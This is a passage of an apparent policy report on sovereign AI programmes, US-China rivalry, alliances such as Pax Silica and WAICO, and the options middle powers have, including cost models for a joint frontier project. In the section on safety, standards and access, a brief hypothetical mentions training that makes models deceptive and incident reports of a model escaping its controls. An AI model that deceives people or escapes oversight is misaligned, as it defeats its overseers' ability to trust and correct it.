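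Transformer gives some American examples. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and in connection with every proposal. This rhetoric may also affect debate in China. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the finished plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

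The lobbying is well documented, but the evidence from Shanghai is one person's comment. Transformer is also not neutral, since its main funder focuses on global catastrophic risks. The article doesn't independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because its author wrote the underlying research with him.

Supporters of racing reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. President Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump has argued that restraint would give up America's edge over China and that winning would itself help deal with the risks. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agreed with this reply in 2018, writing that the rhetoric reflected real changes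 in strategy.

Both sides can be right because they are partly talking about different races. Xi's speech is good evidence that China wants to stop depending on foreign chips, but it doesn't show that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

### Are the United States and China after the same thing?

China's policies emphasise using AI more than reaching AGI. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state programme to build AGI would probably require. The heads of several Chinese companies, including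 DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they spend far less than their American competitors.

American policy offers mixed evidence that the country is racing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which suggests a race for the frontier. But Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and the government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that the government isn't consistently racing. If it expected the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the world, it would surely not let China buy the chips.

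In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three reasons to think that no race to AGI had begun: governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and many of the best models had open weights. The claim about free movement already looked doubtful, since *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told leaders in its AI industry to avoid travelling to the United States. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 went further by treating mere use of a model as an export. Still, Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that there was much less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race, and that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public.

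The two governments' goals overlap most in the competition for foreign customers. The United States wants the world to run on American technology, which conflicts directly with China's interest in exporting its own. This contest is mainly commercial, though important for the countries choosing a supplier. The race to superintelligence looks more one-sided, but it could become mutual if Chinese leaders come to believe what Americans say about it.

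### Do more national programmes make the race more dangerous?

Most national programmes probably don't affect the race at the frontier. They are too far behind to threaten the leaders, so a new Swiss translation model, for example, will not lead the United States or China to cut safety tests.

A third country could make the race more dangerous if it came close to the frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public information, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 53 per cent. South Korea is a candidate, but its planned frontier project is small compared with the leaders' projects, and a friendly country would probably bring less enmity than this case assumes.

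National programmes are more likely to add to the danger by helping the race's leaders go faster. American companies such as OpenAI are likely to use new data centres in the Emirates and South Korea. A government that pays for such a site in the name of sovereignty can speed up the frontier race without entering it.

Insurance against a supplier could also ease the pressure to race. Stanford's workshop memo suggests that if open models remain good enough for most purposes, the frontier contest will matter less to many countries. A government with a usable fallback has less to fear from whoever wins. This may calm the countries behind the frontier, but it does little to reassure the two most likely to race. The same memo finds that debates about sovereignty rarely address shared catastrophic risks, so most governments that insure themselves against a supplier aren't yet asking it to slow down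 or test its models more carefully.

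## What does the competition do to international cooperation?

Before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it consulted governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, meaning help with computing, skills and public institutions.

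A government that wants its own AI needs things from abroad, so competition over sovereign AI gives it reasons to cooperate as well as reasons not to. But the competition may change which governments work together, and on what. Weymouth, a political economist, expects rival alliances to replace worldwide rules.

### From trade rules to techno-blocs

Weymouth argues that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit what governments may do to foreign goods and services but hardly touch what a company may do with a technology everyone needs. If Nvidia stopped selling chips to Kenya for reasons of its own, Kenya would have no government to file a complaint against. Agreements on services and intellectual property cover parts of the AI business, but Weymouth thinks they mostly strengthen the big firms by opening markets to them and protecting what they own. Trade law's categories also fit AI badly.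 A humanoid robot that runs a language model is both a good and a service, and different rules apply to each.

Trade law is no better at restraining how governments respond. Export controls, app bans and rules that keep data in the country mostly fall outside WTO rules or are defended under national security exceptions. The usual remedy is a retaliatory tariff, which does little to help a ministry that has lost its cloud service.

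Governments therefore act alone at first, but they soon run into limits because no state has all the chips, energy, money and skilled people it needs. Even the American controls on chips depended on Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make equipment that advanced chip factories need.

In the last step of the argument, governments form techno-blocs, selective alliances of states and firms that control key AI inputs and exclude others. A state can belong to several blocs at once. Unlike an ordinary alliance, a techno-bloc is run partly by companies, and each member trades what it has. In May 2025, for example, Google, Oracle and other American firms announced $80 billion of joint projects with DataVolt, a Saudi-backed company, including $20 billion for data centres in the United States. Nvidia agreed to supply chips to another Saudi firm. Weymouth expects the Gulf states to offer capital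 and energy, while the EU offers access to its market and demands that foreign firms follow its rules.

The argument about material limits is persuasive, and most of the programmes in earlier sections support it. Weymouth's claim that governments form blocs to regain authority over AI firms is more doubtful, because the Saudi deals mainly gave those firms a rich customer.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a formal American bloc. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration with the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Another document, the AI Opportunity statement, has 35 signatories. It commits them to favour pro-growth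 policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026).

Members have promised rather little, and the founding declaration is not binding. On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco, and three more European countries were due to follow. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes plans to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure such as ports and power grids, coordinate against economic coercion, and rely less on vulnerable suppliers. Five working groups will work out the details. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions.

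There isn't much money either. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million, about a fourteenth of what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier model project. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet that works from official documents, could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or officials had spent. The first project, which could receive up to $50 million, is a system for checking cargo in Panama so that trusted shipments of chips and minerals clear customs faster. Applications closed in August, and Bureaucracy Times had found no public record of a winner by 17 November, though it says there may be one.

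The largest planned project is an industrial hub at New Clark City in the Philippines, about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell cites government estimates that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose it, and they say it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Opponents who can delay the project's access to land and water have some of the leverage that taxpayers had in Tilly's account.

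Like a techno-bloc, Pax Silica picks its members and aims to guard key inputs, but it can't compel anyone to do anything. Its membership is also strange for a supply-chain alliance. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but records the criticism that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its aims also fit Weymouth's account of motive badly. The San Francisco text doesn't name China, but its language about coercion and unauthorised technology transfer clearly describes China better than Nvidia. The members want to keep technology away from a rival, which protects American firms instead of restraining them.

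Membership in Pax Silica did not protect countries from the June cutoff. Its second summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline worldwide. On the second day, the Commerce Department let American partners use Mythos 5 again, but not those in Japan or South Korea, both founding members of Pax Silica. Tanner and colleagues report that anonymous participants in a July expert discussion said many signatories wanted reassurance about future access to American models.

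### Selling the whole stack

In July 2025, President Trump ordered a more direct sales effort, the American AI Exports Program. The programme invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government helps with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. It has no members and no common rules, since each buyer negotiates its own deal. The big Gulf deals came two months before the order, so they did not result from the programme.

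China has been selling its own packages for longer. Its Digital Silk Road adds cloud services, cables, surveillance systems and government office software to China's infrastructure projects abroad. In Islamabad, the Chinese company Huawei built a "Safe City" system that recognises faces and tracks suspects, with the help of a cheap Chinese state loan of 850 million yuan. Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. These sales fit his theory much better than Pax Silica does, because a state, its companies and a foreign government each supply part of the deal and the buyer finds it hard to leave afterwards. But they are mostly agreements between two governments, so the word "bloc" somewhat overstates what they create.

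### China's new organisation

China's main diplomatic project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Ten of the original 29 signatories are African, although some participants in the July discussion described WAICO as an exercise in appearances with few African members. They were right that no Western power had signed.

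Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is based on a treaty, and any state may apply to join. Magliveras (2026) explains that it covers only civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need technology with countries that have it, help members build capacity, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if its Council agrees.

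The treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority, provided two-thirds of the members are present. If 38 countries ratified, 26 would have to attend and 18 of them could pass a decision, but if only three ratified, two could make decisions on their own. Magliveras worries that an organisation with so few members would defeat its own purpose.

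EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of the founding members, which by then numbered 38, to approve the treaty. WAICO has therefore delivered almost nothing yet. Participants in the July discussion suggested that China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open-weight models, which require no treaty and also reach non-members.

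WAICO isn't a techno-bloc by Weymouth's definition, because it controls no chips, excludes nobody, and has no companies helping to run it. But its membership leans heavily towards China's partners, so it could become the place where they agree on Chinese standards before anyone else has a say. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards policy for Europeans, calls this an open question.

Kazakhstan has already tested whether a country can belong to both camps by joining Pax Silica in June and signing the WAICO treaty three weeks later.

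### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began in 2023 as a forum for both the United States and China. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park, and each later host has changed the summit's focus.

| Summit | Who signed | Who held back | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No government that attended | Severe risks from the most capable models |
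| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Investment, public benefit and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Access, development and investment |

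The lists of signatories to the AI summit declarations have grown, and both superpowers signed in New Delhi as they had at Bletchley, so rivalry has not steadily destroyed cooperation. But the focus of the summits has changed. The Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. In Paris the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and Macron announced his big investment plan. By New Delhi the hosts were mainly interested in how poorer countries could get AI and use it, which suits governments that want sovereign programmes. Almost nobody objects to access in principle, so a declaration about it is easy to sign, and a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do.

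The United States also used the New Delhi summit to promote its own alliance, Pax Silica, which India signed on the last day (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). At the ceremony, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, presented it as a way to counter efforts that might constrain technological progress, according to *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (News On AIR, 2026).

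### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN has two new AI bodies, neither of which can make binding rules. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel collects evidence. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was the first AI forum that all 193 member states attended on an equal footing.

The United States voted against appointing the panel's members but sent a White House adviser, who spoke in Geneva about adoption, growth and liberty. The panel's first report warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This may help the panel keep the trust of both Washington and Beijing, but it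 leaves the policies to a Dialogue that so far has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

AI companies have gained seats in the universal forums as well as in the blocs. At the G7 summit in June, heads of government had a working lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission whose members, about 44 in all, include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon as well as presidents and prime ministers. Weymouth treats the inclusion of firms as a feature that distinguishes techno-blocs from older multilateral bodies. That distinction is fading, perhaps because governments can't discuss AI in much depth without the people who build it.

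Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed another forum on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which governments would agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place for this because it is small enough to negotiate in and includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Governments have not yet agreed on a text. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so if the G20 talks stall, Britain's own rules may be delayed too.

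### Do sovereign programmes divide countries?

One view is that sovereign programmes fragment AI governance. Its supporters can point to the two rival membership lists, and to experts in the July discussion who feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together make everyone think in terms of two camps. Rules also seem to be getting looser. Mark and Morison's comparison of the United States, the EU and China, as described by Hu and colleagues, found that all three began to soften their regulation after 2024 to favour innovation. The EU has since delayed its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, although partly because technical standards were unfinished.

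Most of this evidence concerns the rivalry between suppliers, not the programmes of the countries that buy from them. A Swiss translation model or an Indian computing centre does not obstruct a common safety rule. National programmes could fragment governance if each came with its own testing rules and certificates, but the Korean and Emirati programmes rely so heavily on American chips that they probably tie those countries more closely to Washington. Regulation has also softened in all three places, which is a kind of convergence, but not one that people worried about safety would want.

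On a more hopeful view, sovereign programmes give weaker states something to bargain with. Hu and colleagues draw on work by Fang and Zhang, who argue that a country leads in technology only if others follow, and that followers can align with a leader, resist it or adapt what it offers. Both superpowers are trying to win followers. China presents itself as a partner that helps countries build their own capacity. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls the American group "an exclusive small circle". The United States has responded with the AI Opportunity statement and a cargo system for Panama.

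But Panama's bargaining power comes from its canal, and the Gulf states' comes from money and energy, so none of them needed a language model to get it. India is the best case for the hopeful view that domestic AI gives a state bargaining power. It has working programmes, it signed Pax Silica, and the United States assured it of continued access during the June cutoff, though its market of 1.4 billion people may have mattered more than the programmes. A domestic fallback helps a government differently, by letting it wait for better terms, but so far there is little evidence of governments using one this way.

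### What Washington and Beijing settle between themselves

Sceptics think all of this matters little compared with relations between the United States and China. When the experts met in July, they doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial in September unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

The two governments then made some progress without the UN. Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to discuss how to notify each other about AI incidents. They reached no binding agreement, and *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative as saying that the meeting brought "no specific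 new AI developments".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the similar statement President Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, although "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the system on. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, which evidently didn't stop the two leaders from discussing safety.

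The sceptics are probably right about controlling the dangers of a frontier race, since no agreement among the other 191 UN members could slow it if Washington and Beijing refused. They are less right about everyday governance, much of which has continued without a deal between the two. At Bletchley, governments commissioned an international report on AI safety, which Bengio leads. Participants in the July discussion said that its categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and risks to whole systems) now appear in Chinese AI law. In July a research academy under China's industry ministry invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. The G7's reporting scheme for AI developers received an updated form in May, although the leaders' texts left it out a month later. Weymouth himself lists work that continues despite the division into blocs, such as the WTO encouraging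 early notice of new AI regulations.

### Safety, standards and access

The effect of competition on cooperation depends on what countries are trying to agree on. They can share some safety findings with almost no disadvantage to themselves. If Chinese and American scientists both learn that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, neither country is worse off because the other knows it. Incident reports are harder to share, because an account of how a model escaped its controls also reveals what the model can do. Inspections are harder still. Rivalry therefore does little harm to shared science and mainly hinders agreements that require one side to check the other's promises. The September and November agreements fit this pattern, since they provide for talks and principles but, as far as anyone has announced, no inspectors.

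Standards give rivals a stronger reason to agree. An AI agent that books a flight has to communicate with the airline's computers, even if the two were built in different countries, and companies lose customers if it can't. But the company whose method becomes the standard gains an advantage, so governments compete over who writes it. The experts in July thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. If they did, a buyer such as Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba, would have to pay for two systems or choose between them.

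Rivalry does the most harm to access, and possibly the most good, because access is what the suppliers are competing over. It has led the United States to withhold chips and, in June, a model. It has also led both countries to offer loans, training and open-weight models to governments they might otherwise have ignored. Those offers last only as long as the supplier finds them useful. Pax Silica's five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, but none is devoted to guaranteeing that members keep access to the models they already use.

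## Can middle powers do better by pooling, specialising or buying access?

Middle powers have economic or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers. No middle power can match the leading American AI companies by itself, and no alliance yet guarantees access to American models. Middle powers can try to build a frontier model together, divide the work among themselves, concentrate on using AI, or bargain for access to another country's systems. A few also hold a chokepoint, an input that others can't easily get elsewhere. In the table, only the entry for the joint project is based on a detailed cost estimate, and the others are rough judgements.

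| Strategy | Cost | Time | Capability gained | Dependence left | Political difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier project | About $500 billion over four years | At least two years | A frontier model, if it works | American chips | Very high |
| Coordinated specialisation | Billions, shared | Several years | A shared fallback | Chips and the best models | High |
| Holding a chokepoint | Large, mostly private | Decades, unless a country has one already | Bargaining power | Everything outside the speciality | Low to keep, high to use |
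| Deployment first | Subscriptions, staff and training | Months to a few years | Better services and productivity | Grows with use | Low |
| Negotiated access | Land, energy, capital or market access | Months | The best models, while the deal lasts | The supplier's government | Moderate |

### A CERN or an Airbus for AI

The economic case for a joint project is that countries can share the cost of training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website that doesn't represent the OECD's position, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Each country has to run the model for its own use, but a group of countries has to train it only once. If ten of them split the cost of a $1 billion training run equally, each pays $100 million and gets the whole model.

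Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, make the same case at greater length. They think that countries relying on imported models risk being cut off and that national champions duplicate each other's spending. They also expect open models to fall further behind once security agencies stop companies from releasing the best ones. A partnership could pool computers, researchers and costly hand-labelled data.

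Their evidence on talent is weaker than it looks because it counts researchers who have emigrated. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but these include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and has no plans to leave. For computing power, they cite five planned EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, though the EU was still tendering for them this year.

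Supporters often mention CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with American companies. A project meant to replace American models would be more like Airbus, because it would need customers and CERN does not. The OECD-hosted post also cites ITER, the international fusion reactor, which is many years behind schedule. The post accepts that AI would need quicker decisions than some earlier projects managed.

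Governments may also be unwilling to pool sensitive data. The University of Bristol and GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, are working on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This helps keep the data confidential but doesn't provide more chips.

### A $500 billion estimate

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote the most detailed plan for a joint frontier project, *The Moonshot* (2026), just after the American government cut off Fable 5 in June. Leicht estimates that the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

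| Item | Cost, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, though Leicht says the chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster in 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. Their figure is much lower mainly because it covers one cluster, while Leicht budgets for about as much computing as a major American company plans to install. Developers need most of that computing for experiments, further training and running the AI agents that write their code.

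Leicht's most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.5 per cent of their combined annual output. The CHIPS Act's semiconductor funding, in total, equalled about 0.2 per cent of one year's US output. They could afford this, but their governments have never spent close to that much on AI.

Keeping the members together would be harder. The United States could offer one of them data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left, so the plan has members hand over most of their money at the start, with no way to get it back. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. A private-style company would run the research, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. That might keep ministers from slowing the work, but parliaments would have little say over a company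 they had paid for and that might build something dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a third contender near the frontier usually made a disaster more likely.

Leicht values recent employees of the leading companies more than famous scientists, because the former employees bring unpublished methods. The plan includes about 150 senior researchers, each paid $5 million to $8 million a year, and 3,000 other staff. Hiring has to happen soon, because companies are increasingly separating their teams and limiting the spread of secrets.

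Demand may be the biggest problem. A frontier model stays at the frontier for about three months, by Leicht's estimate, and American companies pay for the next one with revenue from a huge market. The coalition would have to subsidise its company and perhaps push domestic firms to use its models. If the models were worse than American ones, using them would make those firms less competitive.

The project would also have to buy its chips from American companies, and the American government could block the sale. Leicht doesn't expect governments to go ahead, and wrote the essay partly to show what they would have to pay if they were serious.

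### Catching up and following behind

A group of countries with $1 billion a year could nearly pay for the projected cost of the leading training run of 2026. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of such a run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, or about 2.4-fold a year. Meanwhile, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

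Everything in the table starts at $1 billion. The last column shows the price of a fixed amount of work done at the quality of today's best model.

| Year | Frontier run, if costs double | Frontier run, if costs triple | Same work at today's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $2 billion | $3 billion | $77 million |
| 2 | $4 billion | $9 billion | $5.9 million |
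| 3 | $8 billion | $27 billion | $0.46 million |

After three years, the yearly budget pays for between 1/27 and 1/8 of a frontier training run. If Epoch's trend continues, the country could use less than 1/2,000 of that budget to buy the same work that once took all of it. But that price is available only if someone else has trained the model and lets the country use it.

A country can also train its own models and stay some distance behind the leader. Let $F$ be the cost of the leader's current run, and suppose it grows by a factor $g$ each year. Better algorithms cut the cost of reproducing any given model by a factor $a$ each year. Staying $L$ years behind then costs

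$$B = \frac{F}{(g \times a)^L}$$

A follower that reproduces the leader's model of $L$ years ago saves money because that model cost less to train than the leader's current one and has since become cheaper to reproduce. If the leader's training costs grow by a factor of $g = 2.4$ a year and the cost of reproducing a given model falls by a factor of $a = 2.8$ a year, staying six months behind costs about 39 per cent of the leader's current training run, one year behind 15 per cent, and two years behind 2 per cent. The value of $a$ is the annual equivalent of the estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a halving every eight months.

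A follower still has to raise its spending 2.4-fold every year to stay the same distance behind. With a fixed budget of $1 billion, it falls another five and a half months behind each year, even though its models keep improving. All these figures exclude staff and experiments, so the actual costs would be higher.

Leicht argues that following solves the wrong problem. If the United States withholds its best models and they prove decisive, a follower would be too far behind for its own models to help. If the United States doesn't withhold them, buying access is cheaper than following. Withheld models would also be harder to copy, which would lower $a$ in the formula. If $a$ fell to 1, staying a year behind would cost 42 per cent as much as the leader's run, instead of 15 per cent.

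But the June cutoff fit neither of Leicht's cases, because it was short and older models kept working. A slightly outdated model is good insurance against interruptions like this, and Leicht accepts that followers are useful for private data and slightly weaken American leverage. How much a lag matters depends largely on whether the job involves an opponent. A canton translating letters needs the same quality next year as this year, so a fixed budget buys more translation over time. A bank defending against hackers needs a model about as good as theirs, so a two-year lag could be disastrous.

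### Canada, Germany and Cohere

Canada and Germany are pooling resources on a much smaller scale. According to *Stronger together* (2026), an article on the German information site deutschland.de, their Sovereign Technology Alliance covers AI and is part of a strategic partnership that extends to defence. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) reports that on 3 November the two countries' ministers discussed building on the alliance. They also discussed recent commitments to invest in LawZero, a Canadian non-profit developing safer AI, and to support the growth of the AI company Cohere.

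Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses and governments, announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April. The German retail group Schwarz, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million (Goldman, 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*). The companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Cohere said the combined company would have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

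The merger still needed regulatory approval in September. The Canadian release of 3 November refers to Cohere "following its merger", which suggests that the deal has closed, but the release does not announce the closing.

The Canadian government is also becoming a shareholder in Cohere. It has committed to invest up to C$1.6 billion, alongside Schwarz, the telephone company Bell and Nvidia (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). That is about US$1.14 billion (Chang, *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, 2026). In return, Cohere has promised to stay Canadian. The whole funding round could reach C$7 billion, or roughly US$5 billion (Potter, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, 2026).

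Even the full funding round would be about 1 per cent of Leicht's budget, so Cohere is unlikely to catch the leaders in general-purpose models with this funding. It could still do well as a follower that governments trust with confidential work. Germany has more reason to worry about control, because its best-known language-model developer will belong to a company in which another state is a major investor. The second headquarters in Berlin helps keep jobs and skills in Germany but doesn't give the German government a vote.

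### Dividing the work

Countries can benefit from each other's strengths without building a frontier model together. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) starts from the "N-2 problem". In a world of $N$ states, only the United States and China can hope to control the whole AI stack, so the other $N-2$ depend on one or both. The paper scores seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven ways of governing it. Outside the two superpowers, economies are rarely strong in both. Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing but is weak in governance, while the EU and India are strong in governance but weak in production.

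García-Herrero and Dutta propose coordinated specialisation, in which each member contributes what it does best under shared rules. The members also keep a modest pool of computing power, so that if a superpower cuts them off, they can move critical work there and negotiate from that position. García-Herrero and Dutta describe the aim as "reversibility, not immunity". A single country can also run open models on its own machines for essential services, so their claim that coordinated specialisation is the only response open to the other states is too strong.

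A pool works like mutual insurance, which is most useful when the members don't all suffer the same loss at once. If the United States had a dispute with Canada alone, Canadian ministries could move work to European computers. But an American ban on chip sales to the whole group would disrupt every member's supply of replacement chips.

García-Herrero and Dutta already see parts of the arrangement in EuroHPC, India Stack (India's public digital systems) and a digital economy agreement in Southeast Asia. EuroHPC is the closest to a shared pool, and on 30 October it gained Canada as a member. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, reports that Canadian researchers and companies will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 chips. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was open to adding the public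 supercomputer that Canada plans to build under a C$890 million programme.

A right to apply for time on JUPITER would not guarantee Canada access in an emergency. Canada would also need a reliable connection and an agreement on whose work JUPITER drops when a member loses its usual supplier. About 80 per cent of Canadian internet traffic passes through the United States, and the plan for a new cable to Europe is at an early stage.

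Countries can also share the work of making models available. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, gives people around the world web access to Switzerland's Apertus and other open models. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan want middle powers to expand such services. They also want middle powers to pool energy, computing, data and talent, because easier access won't make the models better.

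### What a chokepoint buys

The Netherlands and Taiwan already specialise in chip technology that the whole world needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker. Chatham House advises other middle powers to look for similar niches, concentrate on one or two, and block foreign takeovers of important companies, but it admits that nobody knows which companies will be in this position in the 2030s. TSMC has been operating since 1987, so specialising does not suit a government that wants results before the next election.

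A chokepoint also works slowly as a threat. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, chip factories would keep running on the machines they have, and the shortage of new capacity would build up over months or years. By contrast, the American government made a model unavailable within hours. Dutch officials would have to endure lost sales and American retaliation for a long time before their own pressure had much effect.

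Leicht suggests using the threat more narrowly. The coalition would restrict supplies to the United States only if Washington blocked chip sales to the joint project, and Nvidia, which needs those supplies, would lobby for a compromise. This is plausible, but the coalition would use up its best bargaining asset to get permission to buy chips, and it would still have to build the model.

The profits from a chokepoint are easier to use. ASML led a $2 billion investment in the French company Mistral in September 2025 and agreed to use its AI, so profits from chipmaking equipment helped pay for work on AI models. The deal left Dutch ministries as dependent on foreign models as before.

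### Using AI first

Other analysts think middle powers worry too much about who makes the models. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest contributors to the London defence institute, argues that countries gain more by building AI into the work of factories, hospitals and shipping than by training a slightly better model, because a model close to the best available is good enough for most of that work. It makes an exception for some military uses, where a few milliseconds could matter.

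One proposal is a partnership in which Britain and Canada would buy AI systems together, accept the same standards and share testing. A joint fund would pay for military systems that are ready to use, and engineers could move easily between the two countries. Joint buying is the most promising part, because it is cheap and gives two medium-sized customers the bargaining power of a larger one.

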